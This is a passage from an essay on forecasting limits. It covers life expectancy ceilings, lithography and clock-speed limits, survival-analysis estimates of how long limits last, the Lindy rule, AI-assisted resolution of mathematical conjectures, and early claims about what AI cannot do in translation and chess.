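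Ronald Lee, a Berkeley demographer who contributed to the same Swedish Social Insurance Agency volume, accepted this for countries where few people die young. It doesn't explain the nineteenth century, when many did. Lee applied constant percentage cuts to Swedish death rates from 1861 and got a curve that rose steeply and then flattened. He concluded that he could not explain the straight line and so had no reason to expect it to continue or to stop.

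Lee also found that the line was less straight than it looked. The men's record rose by 0.26 years per year from 1900 to 1950 but by only 0.15 from 1950 to 2000. For women the pace fell from 0.27 to 0.23, too small a drop to settle whether their line was straight.

Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues questioned the data in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?* They removed early figures from Norway, where death registration was incomplete, and from New Zealand, whose non-Maori population consisted largely of unusually healthy immigrants. Without those figures, the record rises in three stretches, by 0.31 years per year from 1870 to 1960, 0.23 from 1960 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2009 to 2019. These results are tentative and come from a conference abstract, but they agree with earlier work by Jacques Vallin and France Meslé on the first two stretches. Removing the New Zealand figures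 also weakens the earliest case on the list, because the women who passed Dublin's ceiling in 1921 belonged to that non-Maori population.

*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* attributes the changes in pace to different sources of progress. Life expectancy rose quickly because of the fight against infectious diseases, then more slowly as deaths from heart disease fell. Future gains depend on innovations whose timing nobody can yet predict.

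People who trusted the straight line have also been wrong. Spijker and colleagues point out that on the old trend, life expectancy for Japanese women should have reached 90 by 2019. It was between 87 and 88 that year, and still about 87 in 2024, after the Covid-19 pandemic.

Waldron compares the US Social Security Administration's successive forecasts of life expectancy in 2000 with the actual figures and finds errors in both directions. The 1952 forecast was too low by 2.6 years for men and 3.9 for women, and the 1974 forecast was too low by 5.0 and 2.5. In 1980 the forecast for men was still 1.2 years too low, but the one for women was 1.8 years too high. Olshansky attributes the errors to officials extrapolating the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s, then the rapid progress of the 1970s. A list of broken ceilings would hide this pattern because it would include only the forecasts that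 were too low.

### The oldest possible person

Claims of a ceiling on how long any person can live are much older than claims of a ceiling on the *average* lifespan. According to *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, the Hebrews of the late Bronze Age regarded 80 years as the maximum, and the Romans officially set it at 100 or 110. Wilmoth, in *In Search of Limits*, found no demographic evidence for any fixed maximum. He agreed with two other researchers that the idea had become established because people cited one another.

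Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg revived the idea of a natural limit to human lifespan in *Nature* in 2016. They found that, in four countries with good records, the age of the oldest person to die each year rose until the mid-1990s and then stopped rising. They concluded that the limit is about 115 years and that only rare individuals exceed it. One was Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122.

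*Nature* published five critical commentaries the following June. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), some critics thought the data could not show whether there was a limit, and others thought any plateau was nearer 125. Nick Brown, Casper Albers and Stuart Ritchie listed four serious flaws. The University of Groningen's *Criticism of research on upper limit to human lifespan* (2017) drew attention to the influence of one woman, Calment. She died near the start of the period in which ages supposedly declined, and an extreme value at the start of a short series tilts the fitted line downwards.

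Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, blamed uneven sample sizes, rounding errors and a mishandled logarithm. Their own estimate of the limit rose over time.

Calment's record still stands after 29 years, but that doesn't show she was close to a limit. Pearce and Raftery explain that the risk of death seems to stop rising at about age 110 and stays near 50 per cent a year. About one 110-year-old in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would then reach 120, and one in a million (1/2²⁰) would reach 130. Raising the likely record by one year takes about twice as many people reaching 110, so a record can last for decades even if there is no limit. Pearce and Raftery expect far more people to reach 110, and they give an 89 per cent chance that somebody reaches 126 this century but only a 13 per cent chance that somebody reaches 130.

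Forecasters disagree about how surprising it is that Calment's longevity record has stood for so long. *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, reports two estimates of the chance of a new record between 1997 and 2017, one of 20 per cent and the other of 75 per cent. Earlier records had lasted about twelve years on average, though one lasted 52. With so few people to study, the 115-year limit looks poorly supported, but its critics have not shown that no limit exists.

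### The slowdown

In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined average lifespan in the eight countries where it was highest, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains had slowed considerably between 1990 and 2019, and concluded that radical life extension, which they defined as gaining three years per decade, was implausible this century. Olshansky described the result as "a definitive yes" to his 1990 predictions, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

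Olshansky's record is mixed. He was right that gains would slow, and his limit of 85 for the two sexes together has held in every large country. But his team also wrote in 1990 that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years without a breakthrough against ageing, and Japanese women passed that in 1996. Smithsonian magazine's *Human lifespan might be about to hit a ceiling, experts say* described the slowdown as a sign of a possible biological limit, but gains can also slow for social reasons, as they did in the United States when drug deaths rose. Critics quoted in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* complained that Olshansky's 2024 paper stated the obvious, because nobody should expect faster gains without a breakthrough against ageing. The same article quotes the ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein, who said the ceiling on average lifespan is probably close to 100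 for people with unmodified biology.

*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) measures how long people born in the same year actually live. Most members of recent generations are still alive, so the researchers used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths among people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

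Between the generations born in 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave smaller gains for later generations, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a reduction of 37 to 52 per cent. None projected an average of 100 for any generation born by 2000.

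In Switzerland, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from deaths under age five and 70 per cent from deaths under twenty. Every generation in the study was already at least twenty years old, so these deaths were observed rather than forecast. Olshansky's argument that the gains from saving children come only once therefore looks much stronger for whole generations than Oeppen and Vaupel thought.

Andrade and colleagues tested their result in two ways. They first used five of the methods to forecast lifespans for the generations born from 1919 to 1938, which demographers already knew. Some of the forecasts were too pessimistic. For the leading country, the error of the worst method, Lee-Carter, was 79 per cent as large as the gap it now forecast between the old trend and the new one. For the best method, the figure was 13 per cent. One method's error for the median country was slightly larger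 than its forecast gap, though its estimates were very imprecise. The test supports the direction of the result more strongly than its exact size.

The other test had death rates falling twice as fast as forecast. This raised Swiss gains from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier pace. A breakthrough against ageing could have a larger effect, and Andrade and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence for or against a biological limit.

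Life expectancy has kept rising in the regions where it is highest. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. The table gives the average gain in life expectancy in days per year. Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line corresponds to a gain of about 91 days per year.

| Group | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
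|---|---|---|---|
| Women, leading tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| Women, bottom tenth | 94 | 75 | 39 |
| Men, leading tenth | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Men, bottom tenth | 129 | 106 | 59 |

Bonnet and colleagues describe gains in life expectancy in the leading regions as remarkably stable and rightly conclude that people can still extend longevity. The collapse of gains in the lagging regions was a much larger change, and it coincided with worsening death rates at ages 55 to 74, especially in Germany and France. A limit of the human body can't explain this, because neighbouring regions do better. But "stable" is a generous description for women in the leading regions, whose gains fell by about a quarter, to roughly half of Oeppen and Vaupel's pace.

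### Why broken ceilings don't rule out a real one

Suppose that life expectancy has a true ceiling of 95. It would still have passed every ceiling that experts placed below 87, on the same dates as if there were no true ceiling. The broken ceilings are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they favor neither. They do show that experts are bad at locating ceilings, particularly when they place them just above what people have already achieved.

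Oeppen and Vaupel's own test is more useful. If life expectancy is nearing a ceiling, its rise should slow first, and record life expectancy has risen more slowly since they wrote. This makes a nearby ceiling somewhat more likely, but the rise would also slow for a while if one source of gains had run out and another was about to take over.

Someone who cites the demographers against a predicted AI ceiling can fairly conclude that experts often put ceilings too low, but not that progress has no ceiling, or even that the next predicted ceiling will be wrong.

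### Computer chips

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a mask, and diffraction limits how fine the pattern can be, as it does in a microscope. The smallest feature is roughly

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / *NA*

Here *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and *k* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines printed in one exposure. Around 1980 many engineers expected this method, optical lithography, to reach its limit at features of about 1,000 nanometres. They repeatedly postponed the date they predicted for this limit. Rebecca Henderson, who traced these forecasts in 1995, found that engineers had treated the current performance of lenses, light sources and chemicals as fixed. IBM and others spent heavily on X-ray lithography as a successor, but it never reached mass production.

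Engineers eventually used 193-nanometre light with water between the lens and the chip, which raised *NA* to 1.35. The formula then gives 0.25 × 193/1.35, or about 36 nanometres. They printed finer patterns in several passes, and around 2019 the leading factories began using 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet light for the finest layers. The formula held throughout, and the forecasts failed because engineers changed the numbers that go into it.

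Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has continued past many of the dates predicted for its end. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting its end also doubled every two years. There is no agreed count of how many predictions were wrong, because the doublings have become slower and more expensive. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia said the law was dead, and within days the head of Intel disagreed.

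Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, did run into a limit. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a more than hundredfold increase. Around 2000, Intel expected the design behind the 3.8-gigahertz chip to reach 10 gigahertz. It cancelled a 4-gigahertz version in 2004, and two decades later the fastest desktop processors peaked at a little over 6 gigahertz.

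The cause was heat. Power use grows with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, which kept the heat from each square millimetre roughly constant. By the mid-2000s, lowering it much further would have made transistors leak too much current when switched off. Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead of raising the clock speed, so computers kept getting faster at work that programmers could divide up.

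The chip industry has seen a long run of limits predicted too early and one real limit, with some of the same engineers involved in both. Someone who had learned from lithography to ignore warnings about limits would have been badly wrong about clock speed in 2003.

### Audits of forecasts that something would happen

The cases so far mostly concern pessimists. Judging whether they predict worse than anyone else also requires the record of people who said that a technology would arrive.

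In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included home computers and pocket telephones, but also programmed dreams, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and human hibernation for months at a time. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge all one hundred, and fewer than half had arrived on time. The success rate was about 80 per cent in computing and communications and below 50 per cent in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the steady, measurable improvement of the underlying hardware.

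Someone who had answered "not by 2000" to each item on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right more than half the time overall, but only about one time in five in computing. This is a useful base rate for pessimism, but Kahn and Wiener chose the items because they looked likely, so pessimists would presumably do better on a list of less promising ideas.

Kahn and Wiener also listed possibilities they considered important but less likely by 2000, including fusion power, room-temperature superconductors, suspended animation and "true" artificial intelligence. None of these four had arrived by then. Albright's audit covered only the hundred items they considered likely, so his success rate leaves out the doubts that proved correct.

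Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict in 2018, when they asked experts to score forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Accuracy was high overall, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Two audits with different forecasters and judges found the same advantage for information technology. But Kott and Perconti's forecasters were mostly describing developments that military laboratories were already pursuing, so their success is less impressive.

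In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for collections of past forecasts that were precise enough to score, but could not find a hit rate he trusted. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, few gave probabilities, and in many cases nobody could tell how hard the questions had been. Difficulty matters because a forecaster who says that cars will still have wheels in 20 years deserves little credit for being right. Psychologists have much better evidence about forecasts of a year or so, from tournaments that ask everyone the same questions and score the answers.

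His objections apply to Albright's figures too. An 80 per cent success rate in computing may reflect good judgement or easy questions, and we can't tell which from the audit. I would still use the rate as a warning to anyone who doubts a specific, dated forecast about computers, but I would give it much less weight against a claim that something is impossible.

Hardly any of the forecasts in these audits are claims that something will never happen, because auditors choose statements they can score, which means statements with a date. They can mark "not by 2000" right or wrong in 2000. Unless someone proves a claim of "never", they can only leave it open until somebody succeeds, and then mark it wrong.

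## How long limits last before they are overcome

A claim that something will "never" be done can stand for centuries, so any record of limits includes both limits that have been overcome and limits that still stand. Averaging only the lifetimes of those that have been overcome underestimates how long limits last, because the longest-lasting limits are the most likely to still stand.

Suppose a historian follows ten limits. Four were overcome, after 10, 30, 60 and 120 years. The other six still stand, after 50, 80, 100, 150, 150 and 200 years. The four that were overcome lasted 55 years on average, but five of the six that still stand have already lasted longer than that.

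Each limit that still stands is a *censored case*, meaning that the historian knows how long it has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total. Leaving these cases out introduces survivorship bias into estimates of how long limits last. Treating all six as if they fell today is better, but the resulting average of 95 years is still wrong because some of the six will presumably stand for much longer.

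### Two ways to use the unfinished cases

The simplest correction assumes that limits break at a constant rate. The ten limits stood for a combined 950 years, and four of them broke in that time. The estimated rate is 4/950, or about 0.42 per cent a year.

The years that unbroken limits have lasted count because a limit could have been broken in any of them and was not. If limits are broken at a constant rate λ, the probability of this record is proportional to λ⁴ × *e*^(−950λ), which is largest when λ = 4/950. The mean lifetime is then 950/4, or about 238 years, more than four times the average for the broken limits. The *half-life*, the time by which half of the limits have been broken, is 238 × ln 2, or about 165 years. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long lifetimes raise the mean.

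Four falls are not many. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the half-life runs from about 65 to 600 years.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, works even if the rate at which limits fall changes with age. At each age when a limit fell, the historian counts the limits known to have lasted that long and calculates the share that lasted longer. Multiplying the shares for all such ages up to a given age estimates the share of all limits that last beyond it.

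| Age at which a limit fell | Limits known to have reached that age | Share that got past it | Share still standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 30 years | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 60 years | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 120 years | 4 | 3/4 | 51% |

The limit that has stood for 50 years counts only in the first two rows, because nobody knows yet whether it will last 60. The estimate stays at 51 per cent until the data end at 200 years, so the half-life is longer than 200 years.

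By this method, 49 per cent of limits are broken within 120 years, although only four of the ten have been broken so far. The raw share is too low because some of the unbroken limits are still young. If censoring is ignored, averaging the broken cases makes limits look too short-lived, and counting how many have broken makes them look too durable.

The estimator assumes that a limit the historian stops following is as likely to be overcome later as other limits of the same age. That assumption fails if the historian stops following limits because people have lost interest in them or because somebody has proved them.

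### Limits that never fall

Some limits are permanent, so a half-life does not apply to them. Suppose half of all limits are permanent and the rest have a half-life of 50 years. A new limit then has a 6.5 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years. After a century, only a quarter of the breakable limits remain, so four out of five surviving limits are permanent, and the chance that a survivor falls in the next ten years is 2.6 per cent. The chance is lower because most of the breakable limits have already fallen, not because any limit has become stronger.

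Permanent limits make a Kaplan-Meier curve level off above zero. The curve in the invented example levels off at 51 per cent from year 120. This does not show that about half of the limits are permanent, because only three limits were observed beyond that point, for a combined 140 years. If limits fell at a constant rate of 4 per 950 limit-years, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of seeing none fall in that time. Lifetimes alone rarely distinguish a permanent limit from one that is slow to fall, so the reasons behind a limit still matter.

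### A half-life for mathematical conjectures

Mathematics has some of the best data on lifetimes, because the dates on which people pose and solve problems are often on record. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia, and in 2020 it updated their status. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports the result. A Kaplan-Meier curve of the share still open closely followed a constant rate, with a fitted half-life of 117 years. The chance that such a conjecture is resolved within ten years is then

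1 − 2^(−10/117) = 5.8%

or about 6 per cent. At a constant rate the answer is the same for a conjecture posed last year and one posed in 1800.

Bergal lists several ways memory could distort this estimate. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Conjectures may also become notable because they are hard, which would make the half-life too long for conjectures in general. Very recent solutions may be easier to remember than older ones, and the far end of the curve is based on few cases. The half-life therefore describes conjectures that became famous enough for Wikipedia.

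In 2010 New Scientist published a forecast, based on 18 mathematical problems, that P versus NP had about a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024. As a reader soon complained, all 18 had already been solved, so the sample excluded problems that were still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They could not reject a constant solution rate of 1 per cent a year, which means a half-life of 69 years. They also found signs that the list was missing many conjectures that had lasted a few years or decades.

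Hisano and Sornette put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at 41 per cent, which looks like a mistake. That is the chance of solving a problem posed in 1971, as P versus NP was, within 53 years at 1 per cent a year. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years, so at a constant rate the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was 11 per cent. If the rate had grown by 2 per cent a year from 2012, along with the number of mathematicians, the chance would still have been only about 13 per cent.

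### How far an open problem resembles a limit

An open problem, like a claimed limit, lasts until somebody does something nobody has done before. But people who pose a problem aren't necessarily claiming it is unsolvable, and most hope for an answer.

A conjecture stops being an open problem when mathematicians prove or refute it, but if it states a limit, a proof confirms that limit. The impossibility of squaring the circle, the Unique Games Conjecture, Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis were all once open problems about limits; two were proved and two were refuted. If half of all such problems end in a proof, the 6 per cent chance of a resolution within ten years becomes a 3 per cent chance that the limit is overcome.

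The half-life better fits a claim that nobody will settle a particular question, because any answer would refute it. Some AI ceilings have this form. An example would be a prediction in 2020 that no machine would resolve a famous conjecture. Bergal suggests using the half-life more narrowly, to estimate how long theoretical problems in AI will take to the extent that they resemble problems in mathematics.

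### Why the calendar is a poor clock

Limits fall because people work on them, and the amount of work changes over time. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1850, close to the growth of the world's population, which they used as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians. They concluded that this growth largely hides the true distribution of the conjectures' lifetimes.

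Even if the number of people working on a limit has grown by only 2 per cent a year for a century, their total work equals just 43 years at today's level. If that growth continues, they will do as much again in the next 31 years. If a new tool multiplied their rate of work tenfold overnight, they would need a little over four years. So when a limit has stood for a hundred years, we can't tell from its age alone how much it has been tested or how much testing the next ten years will bring.

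The effort spent trying to overcome a limit is a better measure of how well it has been tested than the number of years it has lasted, but still not a good one. The amateurs who sent the Paris Academy their supposed solutions to squaring the circle worked hard, but thousands of them repeating the same mistakes did not test the limit much more than a few would have.

### What AI did to the half-life

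In 2025 and 2026 AI changed the pace at which people resolve old problems. The table gives five examples.

| Problem | Posed | Resolved | Years open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Nesterov's optimization method always converges | 1983 | 2025 | 42 | Proved |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 | Refuted |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | 1970s | July 2026 | Over 50 | Proved |
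| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 | Refuted |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 | Proved |

AI's role grew quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu settled Nesterov's question. ChatGPT repeatedly produced wrong proofs that contained useful steps, which Ryu fed back to it. He had a simplified version of the result after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Howlett's (2026) *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that by July 2026 an OpenAI model had found a surprisingly short proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them.

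The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the proof on 20 November. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it all compiled without errors and that a second, independently written checker also accepted it.

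The table lists only broken cases, so it can't be used to estimate a new half-life, but it can be compared with what the old one would predict. Four of these problems, along with the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, fell within about six months in 2026. With a half-life of 117 years, about three out of 500 equally famous conjectures would fall each year, or one or two in six months. There may be more than 500 such conjectures, but the old half-life no longer describes how long conjectures last in mathematics.

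Reports of attempts to use AI on open problems are badly skewed towards successes. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has repeatedly warned about this for the Erdős problems, hundreds of questions by Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In a post of 17 January 2026, Tao (2026) wrote that people who try AI on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and that the failures they do report are shared less widely than successes. He pointed to a project that recorded both, where the success rate on the Erdős problems was one or two per cent and most of the successes were on easy ones. Four months after Tao's post, the unit distance conjecture, one of the best known Erdős problems, was resolved.

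Headline counts of successes also need checking. Google DeepMind announced in May that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were parts or versions of seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved.

Some Erdős problems listed as open had been solved long before. On Christmas morning 2025, a student announced that AI had solved problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Earlier, a DeepMind team had solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In a survival analysis, each forgotten solution is a broken limit recorded as still standing, which makes limits seem to last longer than they did.

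Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the reporting problem by fixing their list of conjectures in advance. Bloom chose 68 that were open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI models got one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to write its proof in Lean, so it could find a correct argument and still fail. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3 per cent), and the other four models resolved none.

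At a half-life of 117 years, it takes five years for 3 per cent of conjectures to be settled. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of Bloom's problems, taking at most three days on each. Bloom had also picked hard problems from those still unsolved after months of attempts with AI. The comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems, but it shows how a tool can fail on nearly every problem and still greatly shorten the half-life.

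Unreported failures distort the success rate per attempt much more than they distort lifetimes, because measuring a lifetime requires knowing only when a problem was posed and whether it is still open, not how many people tried to solve it. Following Bloom's 68 conjectures for a few years would give a usable estimate of the half-life of hard problems in the age of AI.

### The Lindy rule

For most limits there is no list of comparable cases to follow. In 1993, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. The idea came from his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He had no reason to think he was seeing it at a special moment, so he treated the timing of his visit as random.

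Let *t* be the age of something and *T* the total time it will last. If the moment of observation is random, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least *s* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *s*, which means that *t*/*T* is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is *t*/(*t* + *s*), and so:

chance that it ends within *s* more years = *s* / (*t* + *s*)

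When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. The median remaining lifetime of something of unknown cause is therefore equal to the time it has already lasted. This is called the *Lindy rule*, a name that comes from an anecdote about comedians' careers.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) derives the same formula without assuming a random visit. Suppose a limit breaks at a constant but unknown rate, and all rates from zero to some maximum seem equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance of lasting *t* years is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, so a limit that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting another *s* years. Lasting a long time is evidence that the rate was low from the start, though it doesn't make the limit any stronger.

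The table applies the rule to a limit that has stood for a century and to one asserted eighteen months ago. It also gives the chances calculated from the old half-life for conjectures, which are the same whatever the limit's age.

| Chance of falling within | Lindy rule, 100 years old | Lindy rule, 18 months old | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 40% | 0.6% |
| 5 years | 5% | 77% | 3% |
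| 10 years | 9% | 87% | 6% |

The rule is poorly suited to new limits, so the middle column is a weaker argument against a new AI ceiling than it appears. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), Gott says he would not use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People likewise hear about a new limit claim because somebody has just made it, so its newness is weak evidence of how long it will last.

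A century-old limit isn't picked at random either. Someone may bring it up because it has lasted unusually long, or because a laboratory has just reported progress against it. Similarly, Gott says the rule should work for a dog picked at random, but not for the youngest or oldest of a group.

The rule also does not specify when a limit starts. Suppose a critic declared eighteen months ago that AI will never do a certain job, and computers had already been failing at that job for 70 years. The rule gives an 87 per cent chance that the limit will be overcome within ten years if we count from the declaration, but about 12 per cent if we count from the first failures.

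The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the derivation itself. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagines prisoners who know that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and who wake to find that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives them a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, although they know they have exactly ten. It also gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

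*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) traces the mistake in Gott's rule to what happens when the observer learns the age. Before then, it is correct to say that half of all observers arrive in the first half of a thing's life. Afterwards, the right method is to take one's prior probabilities for total lifetimes, eliminate lifetimes shorter than the age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. This method agrees with Gott's rule only for one particular set of prior beliefs, and Caves would keep the rule for things with no identifiable time scale.

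Gott's tests don't resolve this objection. He used the rule to give 95 per cent ranges for how much longer 313 world leaders would stay in power, and about 94.5 per cent of the decided cases fell inside. But each range ran from 1/39 to 39 times the leader's time in office so far. Ord shows that, averaged over every moment of every lifetime, the rule's median estimate is too high as often as too low, whatever the true pattern of lifetimes, but the estimate can still be badly wrong nearly every time.

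Gott accepts that better information gives narrower ranges. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the range from Gott's rule was between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and using the constitution and election odds narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, compared with the 2,795 more days Clinton actually served.

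The Lindy rule also assumes that no limit is permanent. It gives Carnot's limit on heat engines, now 202 years old, about a 5 per cent chance of being broken within ten years, which hardly any physicist would accept. Ord notes that if something has some chance of lasting for ever, that chance grows as it ages, but the formula *s*/(*t* + *s*) leaves this out. When a limit has a known basis, that basis is a better guide than the Lindy rule. The rule is most useful for an old limit that nobody can explain, and even then it should use years of serious effort rather than the limit's age, if anyone can estimate them.

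### Breakable but binding for now

A limit that will eventually be overcome can still hold for the whole period a forecast covers. Abbe's limit on the resolution of light microscopes held for generations. If limits have a half-life of 117 years and none is permanent, every limit is eventually overcome, but each still has a 94 per cent chance of lasting the next ten years.

People arguing about AI ceilings often confuse whether a ceiling can be broken with how soon it will be. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that a ceiling is breakable and thinks breakable ceilings of this kind have a half-life of 20 years. The chance that it will be broken within *s* years is then 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−*s*/20)), which is 9 per cent over three years, 26 per cent over ten and 58 per cent over thirty. The forecaster can sensibly expect the ceiling to hold for the next ten years while being 90 per cent sure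 that it will eventually be broken.

If the forecaster were certain that the ceiling could be broken, the chance of it being broken within ten years would rise only from 26 to 29 per cent. Cutting the half-life from 20 years to five would instead raise it to 68 per cent. Another example of a limit that eventually fell is mostly evidence about whether ceilings can be broken. For a ten-year plan, evidence about the half-life matters far more, such as evidence that AI has sped up the work, as it has in mathematics.

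## The record of claims about what AI cannot do

Since the 1950s, people have been making claims about what AI cannot do, so there is a record for AI itself as well as for microscopes and aeroplanes. The AI record is hard to score because some of the best-known claims were milder or stranger than the popular quotations suggest, and many described only what computers could not do yet.

### The box in the pen

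In the 1950s the American government paid several groups to make computers translate Russian. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University who had worked on the problem himself, concluded that his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) described a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, in a story that continues with the sentence "The box was in the pen."

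Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is a playpen. Readers know this at once, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows how big things are.

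Colleagues repeatedly suggested giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know infinitely many facts because they infer most of them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had a serious plan for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

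Bar-Hillel's paper makes two claims about the limits of machine translation, and their outcomes differed. The more cautious claim, that fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human's would not come in the foreseeable future, was right. In 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the American government cancelled its funding, according to a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser (2016). Josselson (1971) wrote that specialists generally accepted Bar-Hillel's view.

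Bar-Hillel's claim about every imaginable program lasted nearly sixty years. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines on Winograd schemas, ambiguous sentences that a reader can resolve only with the kind of everyday knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind. By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 per cent right. They had learned much of this knowledge from their training text, without anyone writing it out for them. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs to know about the world, but wrong that a machine could not acquire this knowledge. A section of his larger survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, also criticised "the overestimation of statistics", though the methods that eventually worked were statistical.

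His central claim was false, but his practical advice would have served anyone planning a translation service in 1960. He wanted computers to do part of the work and a human editor to finish it, which he thought possible within a few years. Translators still check machine output where mistakes would have serious consequences. He also admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his example occur, and that a whole article might contain none.

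### Two misquoted remarks about chess

In 1960 Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of document indexing who had trained as a philosopher, wrote that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He meant that playing a game includes experiencing it, for instance seeing at a glance that the line between two pieces is empty, which a machine would have to calculate. He did not deny that a machine could choose good moves. Compilers of wrong predictions still often quote him alongside the date when computers began to beat good players.

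Taube's argument was poor, since people who have been blind from birth play chess. But no chess result could refute it, including the 1997 win by IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, that no program could yet play even amateur chess. He was mocking the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus's remark was roughly true when he made it, but it was out of date by 1967, when he lost to a program called Mac Hack. People who retell the story often say he had claimed that a computer would never play chess, and they usually leave out Simon's forecast, which was thirty years too early.

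### What Minsky and Papert proved

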